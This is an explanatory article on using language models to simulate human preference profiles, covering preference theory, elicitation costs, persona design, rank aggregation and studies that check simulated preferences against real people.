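# Simulating human preferences with language models, and how reliably the models reason about preferences

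## What a preference profile is and why models are asked to supply one

A preference profile is a record of how each member of a group compares the same set of options. Voters produce one when they rank candidates in an election, as do families when they rank schools for an admissions system. Voting rules, auctions, and other procedures for making a collective choice turn a profile into an outcome, such as a winner or an assignment of places. Collecting the profile is often the part that takes the most work, because someone has to find the people, ask them, and give them time to work out what they want. Researchers and designers have therefore started to use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, to replace some or all of that work.

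Whether this works depends partly on whether the model reproduces people's preferences accurately and partly on whether it reasons correctly from preferences it already has. The two are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Preferences, ties and profiles

The basic unit of a preference profile is one person's comparison of two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from two relations: strict preference, written $A \succ B$ (the person ranks A above B), and indifference, written $A \sim B$ (she finds them equally good). The weaker relation $A \succcurlyeq B$ (she finds A at least as good as B) covers both. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if $A \succcurlyeq B$ and $B \succcurlyeq C$ always imply $A \succcurlyeq C$.

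Suppose a town has one empty plot and four possible uses for it: a garden (G), a library (L), a market (M) or a pool (P). Three residents state their preferences.

| Resident | Stated preferences | Kind of order |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | $G \succ L \succ M \succ P$ | strict ranking |
| Tomas | $L \succ G \sim P \succ M$ | ranking with a tie |
| Ruth | $P \succ G \succ M$, and $L \succ M$ | partial order |

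The three rows together are a preference profile. Ines puts all four options in order. Tomas also compares every pair, but he ranks the garden and the pool equally. Ruth's preferences are incomplete because her row doesn't show how the library compares with the pool or the garden.

Transitivity lets a reader infer comparisons that the residents didn't state. Ruth never compared the pool with the market, but she puts the pool above the garden and the garden above the market, so $P \succ M$ follows, and two of the three residents prefer the pool to the market. The number who prefer the library to the garden could be one or two, because Tomas does, Ines doesn't, and Ruth's row doesn't show which she prefers. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, call a question determined if the stated preferences settle its answer and undetermined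 otherwise.

Transitivity is an idealisation, though most formal methods assume it. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

### Order and amount

Everything in the table is ordinal, meaning it gives the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Any numbers that decrease down the ranking can represent that order. Ines's options could get 4, 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 3, 2 and 1.

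Cardinal preferences, here called utilities, are numbers whose differences show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The standard way to measure them is to find a gamble that the person likes exactly as much as a certain outcome. If Ines would be just as happy with the library for certain as with a 90 per cent chance of the garden and a 10 per cent chance of the market, the library's utility is nine tenths of the way from the market's to the garden's.

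Some decisions need the extra information. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, give an example with two bidders and two items. The first bidder values item A at 4, item B at 3 and the pair at 8; the second values them at 1, 6 and 9. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total of 10. Now raise the second bidder's value for the pair from 9 to 12. Both bidders rank everything exactly as before, but the best allocation gives both items to the second bidder. No amount of ranking data could tell these cases apart. (Adding the bidders' values together also assumes that one person's 6 is comparable with another's, which auction designers get by measuring values in money.)

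Asking a model for scores can hide gaps in a person's preferences. A single utility function can represent someone's preferences exactly only if they are complete and transitive. If Ruth's preferences form only a partial order, an option she prefers to another must get the higher number, but a higher number doesn't show that she prefers it. So if a model scores each of the four uses out of ten for Ruth, its scores compare the library with the garden whether or not she had a view.

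### What a missing comparison can mean

The blank in Ruth's row could mean that nobody asked her, that she thought about it and has no view, or that she thinks the library and the garden are equally good and whoever wrote down her answers left out the tie.

If nobody asked Ruth to compare the library and the garden, she may well have an answer, and asking her once will produce it. If she has no view, exactly one resident prefers the library to the garden, and asking Ruth again will get either no answer or one that depends on how the question was worded. If she is indifferent, the count is the same, but she must also prefer the pool to the library, because she prefers the pool to the garden and ranks the garden and the library equally. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which deals with university admissions in France, describes indifference as information and incomparability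 as a lack of it, so a stated tie constrains the result more than a blank does.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish two readings of a missing preference. It can be an "absence of knowledge", where the person has a preference we don't know, or "knowledge of absence", where we know she has none. Suppose we know only that neither of two options is preferred to a third. If the person has a complete strict ranking, she must prefer the third option to both of the others. If her preferences are incomplete, we can't conclude that. Some preferences do seem to be absent rather than unknown. The encyclopedia mentions a person who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and it isn't obvious that more reflection would help her.

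Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish having no view from being indifferent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to someone who won't choose between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. If an apple is added to the first bundle, an indifferent person should now take that bundle, while someone who still can't choose had no view to begin with. The improvement has to be big enough to notice, or an indifferent person may also fail the test.

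Recorded data often blur these distinctions. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), people may answer that they are indecisive, and that answer is written $\sim$, the usual sign for indifference. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indecision from indifference and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which holds in either case. Incomplete ballots are also ambiguous. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *An autocomplete model for elections*, report that only about 11.6 per cent of the ballots in their main set of Scottish local elections rank every candidate, although voters there are free to do so. A voter who stops after three names may dislike the rest equally, know nothing about them, or have lost patience. Many other jurisdictions limit how many candidates a voter can rank, so a blank there may just mean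 that the voter reached the limit.

### Why full elicitation is costly

Elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions or observing choices. According to Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, eliciting people's full preferences takes a lot of effort because they have to work out what they prefer, which may be the harder part, and then communicate it.

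Ranking $m$ options by comparing pairs is the same problem as sorting a list, which sets a lower limit on the number of comparisons. There are $m!$ possible rankings, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of those that remain, so finding the right one can take at least $\log_2(m!)$ comparisons. That is 22 comparisons per person for ten options and 525 for a hundred, and the number grows in proportion to $m \log m$. Conitzer notes that for several common voting rules, asking only for enough information to find the winner is, in the worst case, as demanding as eliciting full rankings, up to a constant factor.

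Knowing something about people's preferences in advance reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn the rest. Suppose the options lie on a line, like possible sizes of a budget, and everyone has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Conitzer shows that if the order along the line is known, $m - 2 + \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ comparisons are always enough, or 12 for ten options. Much of the hope for language models is that they could save questions in a similar way, because their training text contains a great deal about what sorts of people like what.

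Preferences over bundles are far harder to state in full. When an auction sells several items at once, a bidder may value a combination at more than the sum of its parts (a left shoe and a right shoe) or at less (two umbrellas), so the value of each item alone isn't enough. With $m$ items there are $2^m - 1$ possible bundles, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a million for twenty. Hudson and Sandholm point out that bidders therefore don't bid on every bundle, and that they waste effort on bundles they won't win and miss some they would have won. In their simulations with randomly generated valuations, an auctioneer who chose each question based on earlier answers could find the best allocation by asking only a fraction of the possible questions, and that fraction shrank towards zero as items were added. In the worst case, however, finding even an approximately optimal allocation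 takes an exponential amount of communication.

Asking a model for preferences is cheaper than asking people, but it can still be too expensive. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) wanted 100 simulated voters to rank 100 statements each. Pairwise questions would have taken about 33 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for model use, and cost about $8.25 per profile. No one could get 100 people to make more than 500 comparisons each for that amount. But the experiment needed 180 profiles, which would have cost $1,485, so the researchers judged the method too expensive and looked for another.

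### Where a model comes in

A language model can invent the profile outright. Researchers who test voting rules have long needed artificial voters, and they have mostly drawn them from simple probability models. One such model makes every ranking equally likely, and another makes a ranking less likely the further it is from a central one. Duchin and Tapp observe that these models have only a few parameters and that experiments on voting rules generally use them without calibrating them to real elections, although statisticians have sometimes fitted similar models to election data. Chooi and colleagues instead gave a language model descriptions of people to answer as, called personas. One is a 72-year-old widowed nurse from Missouri, a conservative Catholic who collects vintage medical equipment. The model then ranked the statements as if it were her. Because a persona need not match a real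 person, there may be nobody to check an individual ranking against.

The case is different when a model answers as a proxy for a real person who has told it something about their preferences, because that person can check its answers and is worse off if they are wrong. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built proxies that learn about a bidder by asking questions in ordinary language and then interact with the auction on the bidder's behalf. In their simulated tests, the best design came close to an efficient outcome with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) develops a proxy for assigning students to courses, again to spare participants mental effort.

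A model can also choose the questions and let people answer them. *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (2024) sets out the usual loop: start from what is already known, check whether that is enough to settle the outcome, and if it isn't, ask a question, update and repeat. The hard part is choosing the question. One way is to estimate how much each candidate would reduce uncertainty on average (its expected information gain). In the town's profile, two comparisons are missing from Ruth's row, but only one can affect a majority vote between pairs. Ines and Tomas both prefer the library to the pool, so the library wins that vote whatever Ruth thinks, but the vote between the library and the garden depends on her preference.

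Finally, a model can compute the collective outcome by counting the votes or by finding an allocation that meets a formal condition (a solution concept) such as stability. This step doesn't require a language model. Chooi and colleagues describe the Habermas machine, a system for helping groups find common ground, in which language models draft sixteen statements and a proxy ranks them for each member of the group, but an ordinary voting rule picks the winner. The members themselves then rank four such winners.

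### Matching the people and reasoning correctly

A model can simulate preferences with fidelity, meaning they match those of the people they are meant to describe, and still draw conclusions that don't follow from them. It can also reason correctly from preferences it has simulated inaccurately.

Suppose a model reproduces all three residents' preferences correctly, including the blank for Ruth. When asked whether the library beats the garden, it answers that the library wins two to one. That conclusion is unsupported, even though the profile is accurate, because the model has assumed that Ruth prefers the library. A second model gets Tomas and Ruth right but wrongly has Ines preferring the library to the garden. It concludes that a majority prefers the library whatever Ruth thinks. The inference is valid, but it is no use to the town because the real majority depends on Ruth.

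Testing fidelity requires data from people, but their stated preferences can depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke recount a study in which subjects considered two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing 750,000 dollars a year and a partial one costing 250,000. When asked to choose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Other subjects saw one plan complete and the other with a figure missing, and supplied the figure that would make the two equally good. By that measure, only 12 per cent favoured the full clean-up. The two procedures ought to agree, but a simulator that matched one group's preferences would have been badly wrong about the other's.

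Simulated preferences can also match real ones in some respects but not others. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares simulated answers with the policy choices of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. The models could recover the main political divisions, but in the primary comparisons the variance among simulated people was only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of that among real people, which comparing the divisions alone would not have shown.

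Testing reasoning requires no human data, because the correct answers follow logically from the preferences given. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models, all released in 2025, complete descriptions of the preferences in question, so the tests did not measure fidelity. The models did much worse on undetermined questions than on matching determined ones, and in several settings they got almost none of the undetermined ones right. Stronger models have appeared since, and the gap may have narrowed. As in the town example, their typical mistake was to make an assumption that settled the question, usually without mentioning it.

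## How to build simulated preferences

The basic method is to describe a person to a language model, show it some options and ask which one that person would choose. Researchers began doing this around 2022, when Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used models to re-run studies of human subjects. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave models demographic profiles to answer from, a practice that became known as silicon sampling. Market researchers had mixed results when they simulated consumers. According to *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), Brand and colleagues found in 2023 that simulated willingness to pay for product features matched that of a general audience but not that of particular demographic groups. *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (INFORMS, 2024) reports that Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh tested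 models on choices between a reward now and a reward later. The models didn't match people's patience, and Goli and Singh concluded that using them in place of respondents could mislead.

Since then, researchers have worked on what the description should contain, what sort of answer to ask for, and how to turn many answers into one ranking. Some have also trained models on people's past responses instead of relying on the prompt alone.

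### What the persona contains

The simplest persona is a list of demographic attributes. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a prompt with only sex, age, education and income, and another in which a model expands such data into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies and a most memorable experience. The biography is more lifelike, but the model made up everything beyond the original data, so the biography can't add information about a real respondent.

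*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared personas for 1,052 American adults. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions that were not included in their persona.

| What the persona contained | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
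| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scored 59.3 per cent, about one point less than using demographics. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers two weeks later. Richer personas did not improve predictions of choices in games played for real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the fullest persona and 0.27 with demographics.

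Demographic personas are also more alike than real people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 3.7 to 7.6 per cent of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas with the same attributes did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

A short list of attributes works better when group membership largely settles the choice. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) simulated 27,770 roll-call votes by 710 members on 47 proposals in 2024. The parliament publishes roll-call votes by name, so each simulated vote could be compared with the member's real one. The persona gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. The model then read a speech from each group's representative,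 in random order and with names removed, and voted for or against the proposal or abstained.

The researchers scored the predictions by weighted F1. For each type of vote, this combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real votes that were correctly predicted, and then it averages the types, weighted by how common they are. The best model, a Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, because about 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour. The party provided most of the useful information. In a separate test with a smaller Llama model, the name alone scored 0.681, the name and national party 0.722, and the full list 0.728.

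The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6 per cent of real votes were abstentions. It also did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite side, personas from those groups changed their votes far more than centrist ones did, which suggests that the persona had less influence on their votes. Predicting a vote correctly also doesn't always mean predicting the member's preference correctly, since members sometimes vote with their party against their own view.

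On most questions, which political parties take no position on, telling the model what a person values or how they have judged similar things before helps more than giving their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict people's ratings with and without each kind of description, and measured the information a description supplied by the drop in prediction loss. A person's own earlier ratings supplied the most. Next came a value profile, a short text in which another model inferred from those ratings what the person cares about. On the four large datasets, the profile kept over 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings, and the person can read and correct it, unlike a list of ratings. Demographics added little except in a survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

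*ExpertIVS* (2026) likewise found that demographics added little once the persona included direct evidence of values, though Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions by combining demographics with a value profile. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) reorganised 100 people's survey histories into three sections: background, ways of making decisions, and values. The reorganised version beat the raw transcript by about 1.2 percentage points on two small GPT-5.4 models. Adding the values section to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points, while adding the decision-making section to the other two did not raise it significantly. Nearly all the improvement was on pricing questions, and the values section may have helped partly because it added more relevant text.

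Adding detail to a persona doesn't help if the detail has little to do with the question. Kuric and colleagues simulated 29 real tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. GPT 4.1 picked the people's favourite in 53 per cent of the tasks and GPT 5.2 in 65 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Detailed personas made little difference, perhaps because age, education and personality type don't reveal much about which page layout someone will like. (All three authors work at a company that runs a platform for testing designs on people, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.) When a person's history is long, selecting the relevant parts helps. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, got the clearest gains by retrieving material from the history for each question.

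### What to ask the model for

Asking a model to predict a person's answer may work better than the usual request to answer as that person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares the two on questions from the World Values Survey. Asking how someone from a given country would answer moved the responses towards that country's real ones more clearly than asking the model to be that person. These personas represented whole countries, so the result may not apply to individuals. Asking the model to reason in writing before it chooses can also help. In the European Parliament simulation, this improved the results of three of the four models when the persona was a list of attributes.

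A model can rank all the options in one answer, rate each option separately, or choose between two options at a time. Ratings are quick to collect, but they imply a comparison between every pair of options, even pairs the person has no view on, as the scores for Ruth did. Pairwise choices are slower, since ten options make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if the model sees each pair in both orders. The extra questions may be worthwhile, since *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings built from pairwise choices were more reliable than labels the model gave directly.

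Another advantage of pairwise choices, and also their main risk, is that they force a model to answer where it would otherwise hedge. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their own preferences and let them reply "equal" or "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, the models gave one of those replies between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A forced choice would have turned all of these replies into preferences, and it would fill the gaps in Ruth's row in the same way.

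A designer can also get a probability for each possible answer. Three common ways are to read the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, sample its answer many times, or ask it to state percentages. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses stated percentages because the other methods were infeasible at its scale. It tests whether the percentages are reproducible and consistent, but not whether they match people's choices. Stated percentages can also be ambiguous. The prompt in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tells the model that it is an individual, then asks what percentage it would assign to each option. The answer could mean the chance that this person picks the option or the share of similar people who would.

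Sampling avoids that ambiguity but loses detail at the extremes. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a model made each comparison 16 times, four times under each of four prompts. All 16 choices agreed in 38 to 41 per cent of cases. The scoring method capped these at a probability of about 0.9, so it could not distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

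### PersonaJudge: asking whether, then which

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built simulators from people's own judgements and accepted "no preference" as an answer. The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing A, B or neutral. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, for a total of 4,200. The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers also logged how the annotators used the interface.

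To simulate an annotator's judgement on a new pair, PersonaJudge takes these steps:

1. It draws up to eight of the annotator's earlier judgements from a pool of 40, balanced between neutral ones and ones with a preference.
2. It shows these to a model along with the new pair and asks only whether the annotator would have a preference. If the model says no, the simulated judgement is neutral.
3. If the model says yes, it draws a new set of judgements, this time balanced between A and B with no neutral ones, and asks which reply the annotator would prefer.

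The researchers tested 64 versions on each annotator's other 60 judgements, varying the model, the number of examples, and whether the examples included the explanations or the interface logs. They compared each version with a "Base Judge", the same model answering the same two questions without examples. The average gain was small, from 45.2 to 48.0 per cent correct on harmlessness and from 49.6 to 51.0 on helpfulness. They recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken explanations. This version got 58.1 per cent on harmlessness, 9.9 points above its Base Judge, and 55.8 on helpfulness, 5.8 points above. They picked it after seeing how all 64 did on the same judgements, so a test on new judgements would probably show smaller gains.

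The explanations helped most, and the interface logs often made the predictions worse. The annotator's own examples worked better than other annotators' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the method does pick up something specific to the annotator. But He and colleagues found that PersonaJudge was not significantly better on either task than always guessing the annotator's most common answer. The balanced examples in step 1 may be part of the reason, because they don't show how often the annotator chooses neutral. On helpfulness, annotators who often chose neutral were much harder to simulate, with a correlation of −0.89 between the share of neutral answers and accuracy.

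### HumanLM: training on what lies behind a response

Another approach is to train a model on many people's past responses. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that training a model to imitate what each person wrote teaches it their wording rather than their opinions. Someone who disagrees with a policy might say so bluntly one day and sarcastically the next. In their tests, models trained to imitate responses picked up people's tone but frequently took the opposite side.

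HumanLM instead trains a model to work out six kinds of "latent states" behind a person's response: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. In each round of training, the researchers pick one kind, such as stance, and the model writes several descriptions of the person's stance on, say, a news story. A second model compares each description with what the person wrote and scores it from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model also practises writing whole responses after reasoning about the states, and the second model scores those too.

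The data consisted of about 216,000 responses from about 26,000 users, including news comments, book reviews and emails. A judge model not used in training scored how well each simulated response matched the real one, out of 100. All the scores were low in absolute terms. HumanLM averaged 13.2, and the model it started from scored 9.5. Imitation training lowered that score to 6.5, while reinforcement learning on whole responses alone raised it to about 10.4. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 16.3 per cent, which is the average of HumanLM's relative gains over the best alternative on each dataset. They also had 111 people write a reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4 per cent of them, against 30.6 and 27.9 per cent for the other two models.

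None of this work tested rankings. Still, a simulator that gets the tone right but the stance wrong would mislead anyone using it to predict preferences, because its wrong answers would sound convincing.

### Turning answers into a ranking

Pairwise choices still have to become one ranking. A Borda count sorts the options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

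$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

A program finds the scores that best fit the observed choices, then ranks the options by score. Both methods produce a ranking even when the answers are inconsistent, so the designer needs to check the answers first.

It helps to check whether the order of the options affects the model's choice. Suppose a model playing Ines chooses the garden over the library every time the garden comes first, but only one time in five when the library comes first. The average is 60 per cent for the garden, which looks like a mild preference but mostly shows that the model favours whichever option it reads first. Repeating the question in the same order won't reveal this. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* found that sampling added little noise to its scores and that display order mattered more. If reversing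 the order changes the answer, it is safest to leave that pair uncompared.

The model's answers may also form a cycle, in which it prefers the garden to the library, the library to the market, and the market to the garden. The usual explanation is that the model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation. If a model picks the garden over the library 80 per cent of the time and the library over the market 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it picks the garden over the market at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 55 per cent would be 25 points below that minimum.

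They measured these shortfalls in seven open-weight models, using jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They showed the models every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly all cases, the shortfalls were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain, and the models were significantly inconsistent even when the wording and order stayed the same.

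The researchers propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Three rankings are enough to make a cycle. If a model follows $G \succ L \succ M$, $L \succ M \succ G$ and $M \succ G \succ L$ equally often, then G beats L, L beats M and M beats G, each two thirds of the time. Their statistical model gives ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ and a probability $\alpha_k$ of choosing at random:

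$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}} \right].$$

In most cases, using several weighted rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as using a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. For human answers to the dilemmas, one ranking had 59 per cent of the weight and favoured protecting children and pregnant women, while another had 26 per cent and favoured protecting people who were law-abiding or of high status. Extra rankings don't always reflect different values, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations required several rankings partly because Denver was third in some and forty-first in another.

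The evidence against a single ranking is stronger than the evidence for a mixture of rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all its weight on one ranking, so a mixture can't explain the inconsistencies there. Chawla and colleagues also say that their method can't fully separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They tested the models without personas, and adding personas might make the choices more or less consistent.

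If a simulated profile gives each persona a single fitted ranking, that ranking may be a compromise the model rarely follows. A designer could instead keep several weighted rankings for each persona, or leave the unstable pairs unranked and check whether the collective outcome depends on them.

### The case for simulating

The best argument for simulation is that it can answer questions nobody has asked people yet. The fullest personas in the study by Park and colleagues scored 72.8 per cent without using other participants' answers to the questions they were predicting. A conventional statistical model that had learned from those answers scored about the same, at 72.6 per cent. The interviews took about two hours each, but once someone has collected them, a researcher can try a new survey question on all 1,052 simulated people without contacting the real ones again.

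Simulation also costs less than paying people, so a designer can test a voting rule on many artificial electorates, change one feature and repeat the test the same day.

Simulations can run experiments that are impossible with people. Kreutner and colleagues had simulated members of the European Parliament vote again on a proposal as if they had heard only the opposite speeches. No real votes exist to check the results against, so they mainly show how the simulator behaves, and they are evidence about the politicians only if the simulator is accurate.

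Simulated answers can also suggest what to study next. Goli and Singh asked models to explain their choices between rewards now and later, and found that the explanations mentioned risk and uncertainty more as the delay grew. INFORMS presents this as a source of hypotheses to test on people. A model can be useful for this even if it is wrong about how patient people are, as long as some of the reasons it gives turn out to matter to them.

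## How to check simulated preferences against people

One way to check a simulator is to ask people the same questions and count how often its answers match theirs. That count is hard to interpret on its own, since 70 per cent could be excellent on one set of questions and worse than always guessing the most popular answer on another. It also misses some errors. A simulated set of rankings can produce the right winner even when the individual rankings are wrong, or get most individuals right while leaving out every minority view.

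### Four checks and their baselines

A thorough test covers four things:

- Aggregate accuracy: pool everyone's answers and compare the simulated totals with the real ones.
- Individual accuracy: compare each simulated person's judgements with those of the same real person.
- Spread: compare how much the simulated people differ from one another with how much the real people do.
- Sensitivity: ask the simulator again with the options in another order, or with a change of wording that shouldn't matter, and count how many answers change.

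The most important of these measures depends on the use. Predicting which of two slogans more customers will like requires aggregate accuracy. A proxy that bids for one person needs individual accuracy, and a simulated electorate needs a realistic spread of opinion. Sensitivity matters for all three, because an answer that changes with the order of the options isn't a preference between them.

Each score also needs a baseline. Random guessing is the usual choice, but a prediction that uses no information about the person is better. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested both in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. Their accuracy score is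 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
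| Model with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 the model got with no information about the person, and random answers got 0.629. Giving the model all the earlier answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it demographics. It did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues calculated this correlation across people for each outcome, so it measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who score higher than other twins. Correlating across questions for each person gives much higher figures, partly because it rewards a model for predicting that some statements are more popular than others. The twins' averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error you'd expect from surveying ten people.

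Other methods also look weaker when compared with a good baseline. As the previous section noted, PersonaJudge did not significantly beat guessing each annotator's most common answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites the Psych-201 benchmark, on which adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve predictions of individuals.

People change their minds, lose concentration and misread questions, so it is unfair to expect a simulator to match every answer. The usual upper limit is human self-consistency, meaning how well a person's judgements agree when they are repeated or measured in different ways.

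### Kendall's tau

With more than two options, marking each ranking right or wrong throws away a lot of information, since a ranking with two neighbours swapped counts the same as one in reverse order. Kendall's tau compares the rankings pair by pair instead. For $m$ options, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Then

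$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\binom{m}{2}}.$$

Four options make six pairs. Ines, from the town in the first section, ranks $G \succ L \succ M \succ P$. Suppose a simulator predicts $L \succ G \succ P \succ M$. It reverses two pairs, garden and library and market and pool, but gets the other four right, so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6$, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

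If there are no ties, every pair is in either $C$ or $D$, so the share of pairs that agree is $(1 + \tau)/2$. An average tau of 0.22 therefore means that about 61 per cent of pairs agree, or 3.7 out of six, compared with the three expected by chance.

### PRISM-X: people and their simulated twins

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment on people and on simulations of those people. The participants came from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries described themselves in 2023, wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave, and rated chatbot replies. Two years later 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four chat models without knowing which was which:

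- the base model, an ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- a version of it trained on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants;
- a personalised version, which also learned from each participant's own ratings;
- a prompted model, which was a Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and a written description of the participant.

Each participant did four trials. One was on any subject they liked, and the others were on their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four models' replies, and then talked to all four for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

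People liked the personalised model best, followed by the pooled, base and prompted models. On the rating scale, the personalised model averaged 5.8 points above the base model, the pooled model 4.3 points above it, and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. The personalised model's lead over the pooled model was small, and it was not significant when measured by which model people ranked first after the full conversations.

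GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics, their description of their values and what they had written about AI behaviour. In the Sim-Judgement condition, it read the real participant's four conversations and ranked them. In Sim-Dynamic, it received only the instructions for the trial, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. Sim-Dynamic is the more realistic test, because developers who simulate users instead of recruiting people won't have human conversations to show the simulated users.

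Kirk and colleagues compared the pooled results by fitting the Plackett–Luce model separately to the human and simulated rankings from 1,855 matched trials. This model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It gives each option a score and assumes that a person picks their top option with probability proportional to its score, then picks each next option from those that remain in the same way.

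| | Sim-Judgement | Sim-Dynamic | Person's ratings against own ranking | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pooled scores with human ones | 0.99 | 0.98 | | |
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Favourite model matched | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |

The simulation was almost perfect on the pooled measure, but on the individual measures it was only somewhat better than chance, and closer to chance than to the human ceiling. On tau, Sim-Judgement closed a little under two fifths of the gap between chance and the ceiling, and Sim-Dynamic closed about one fifth.

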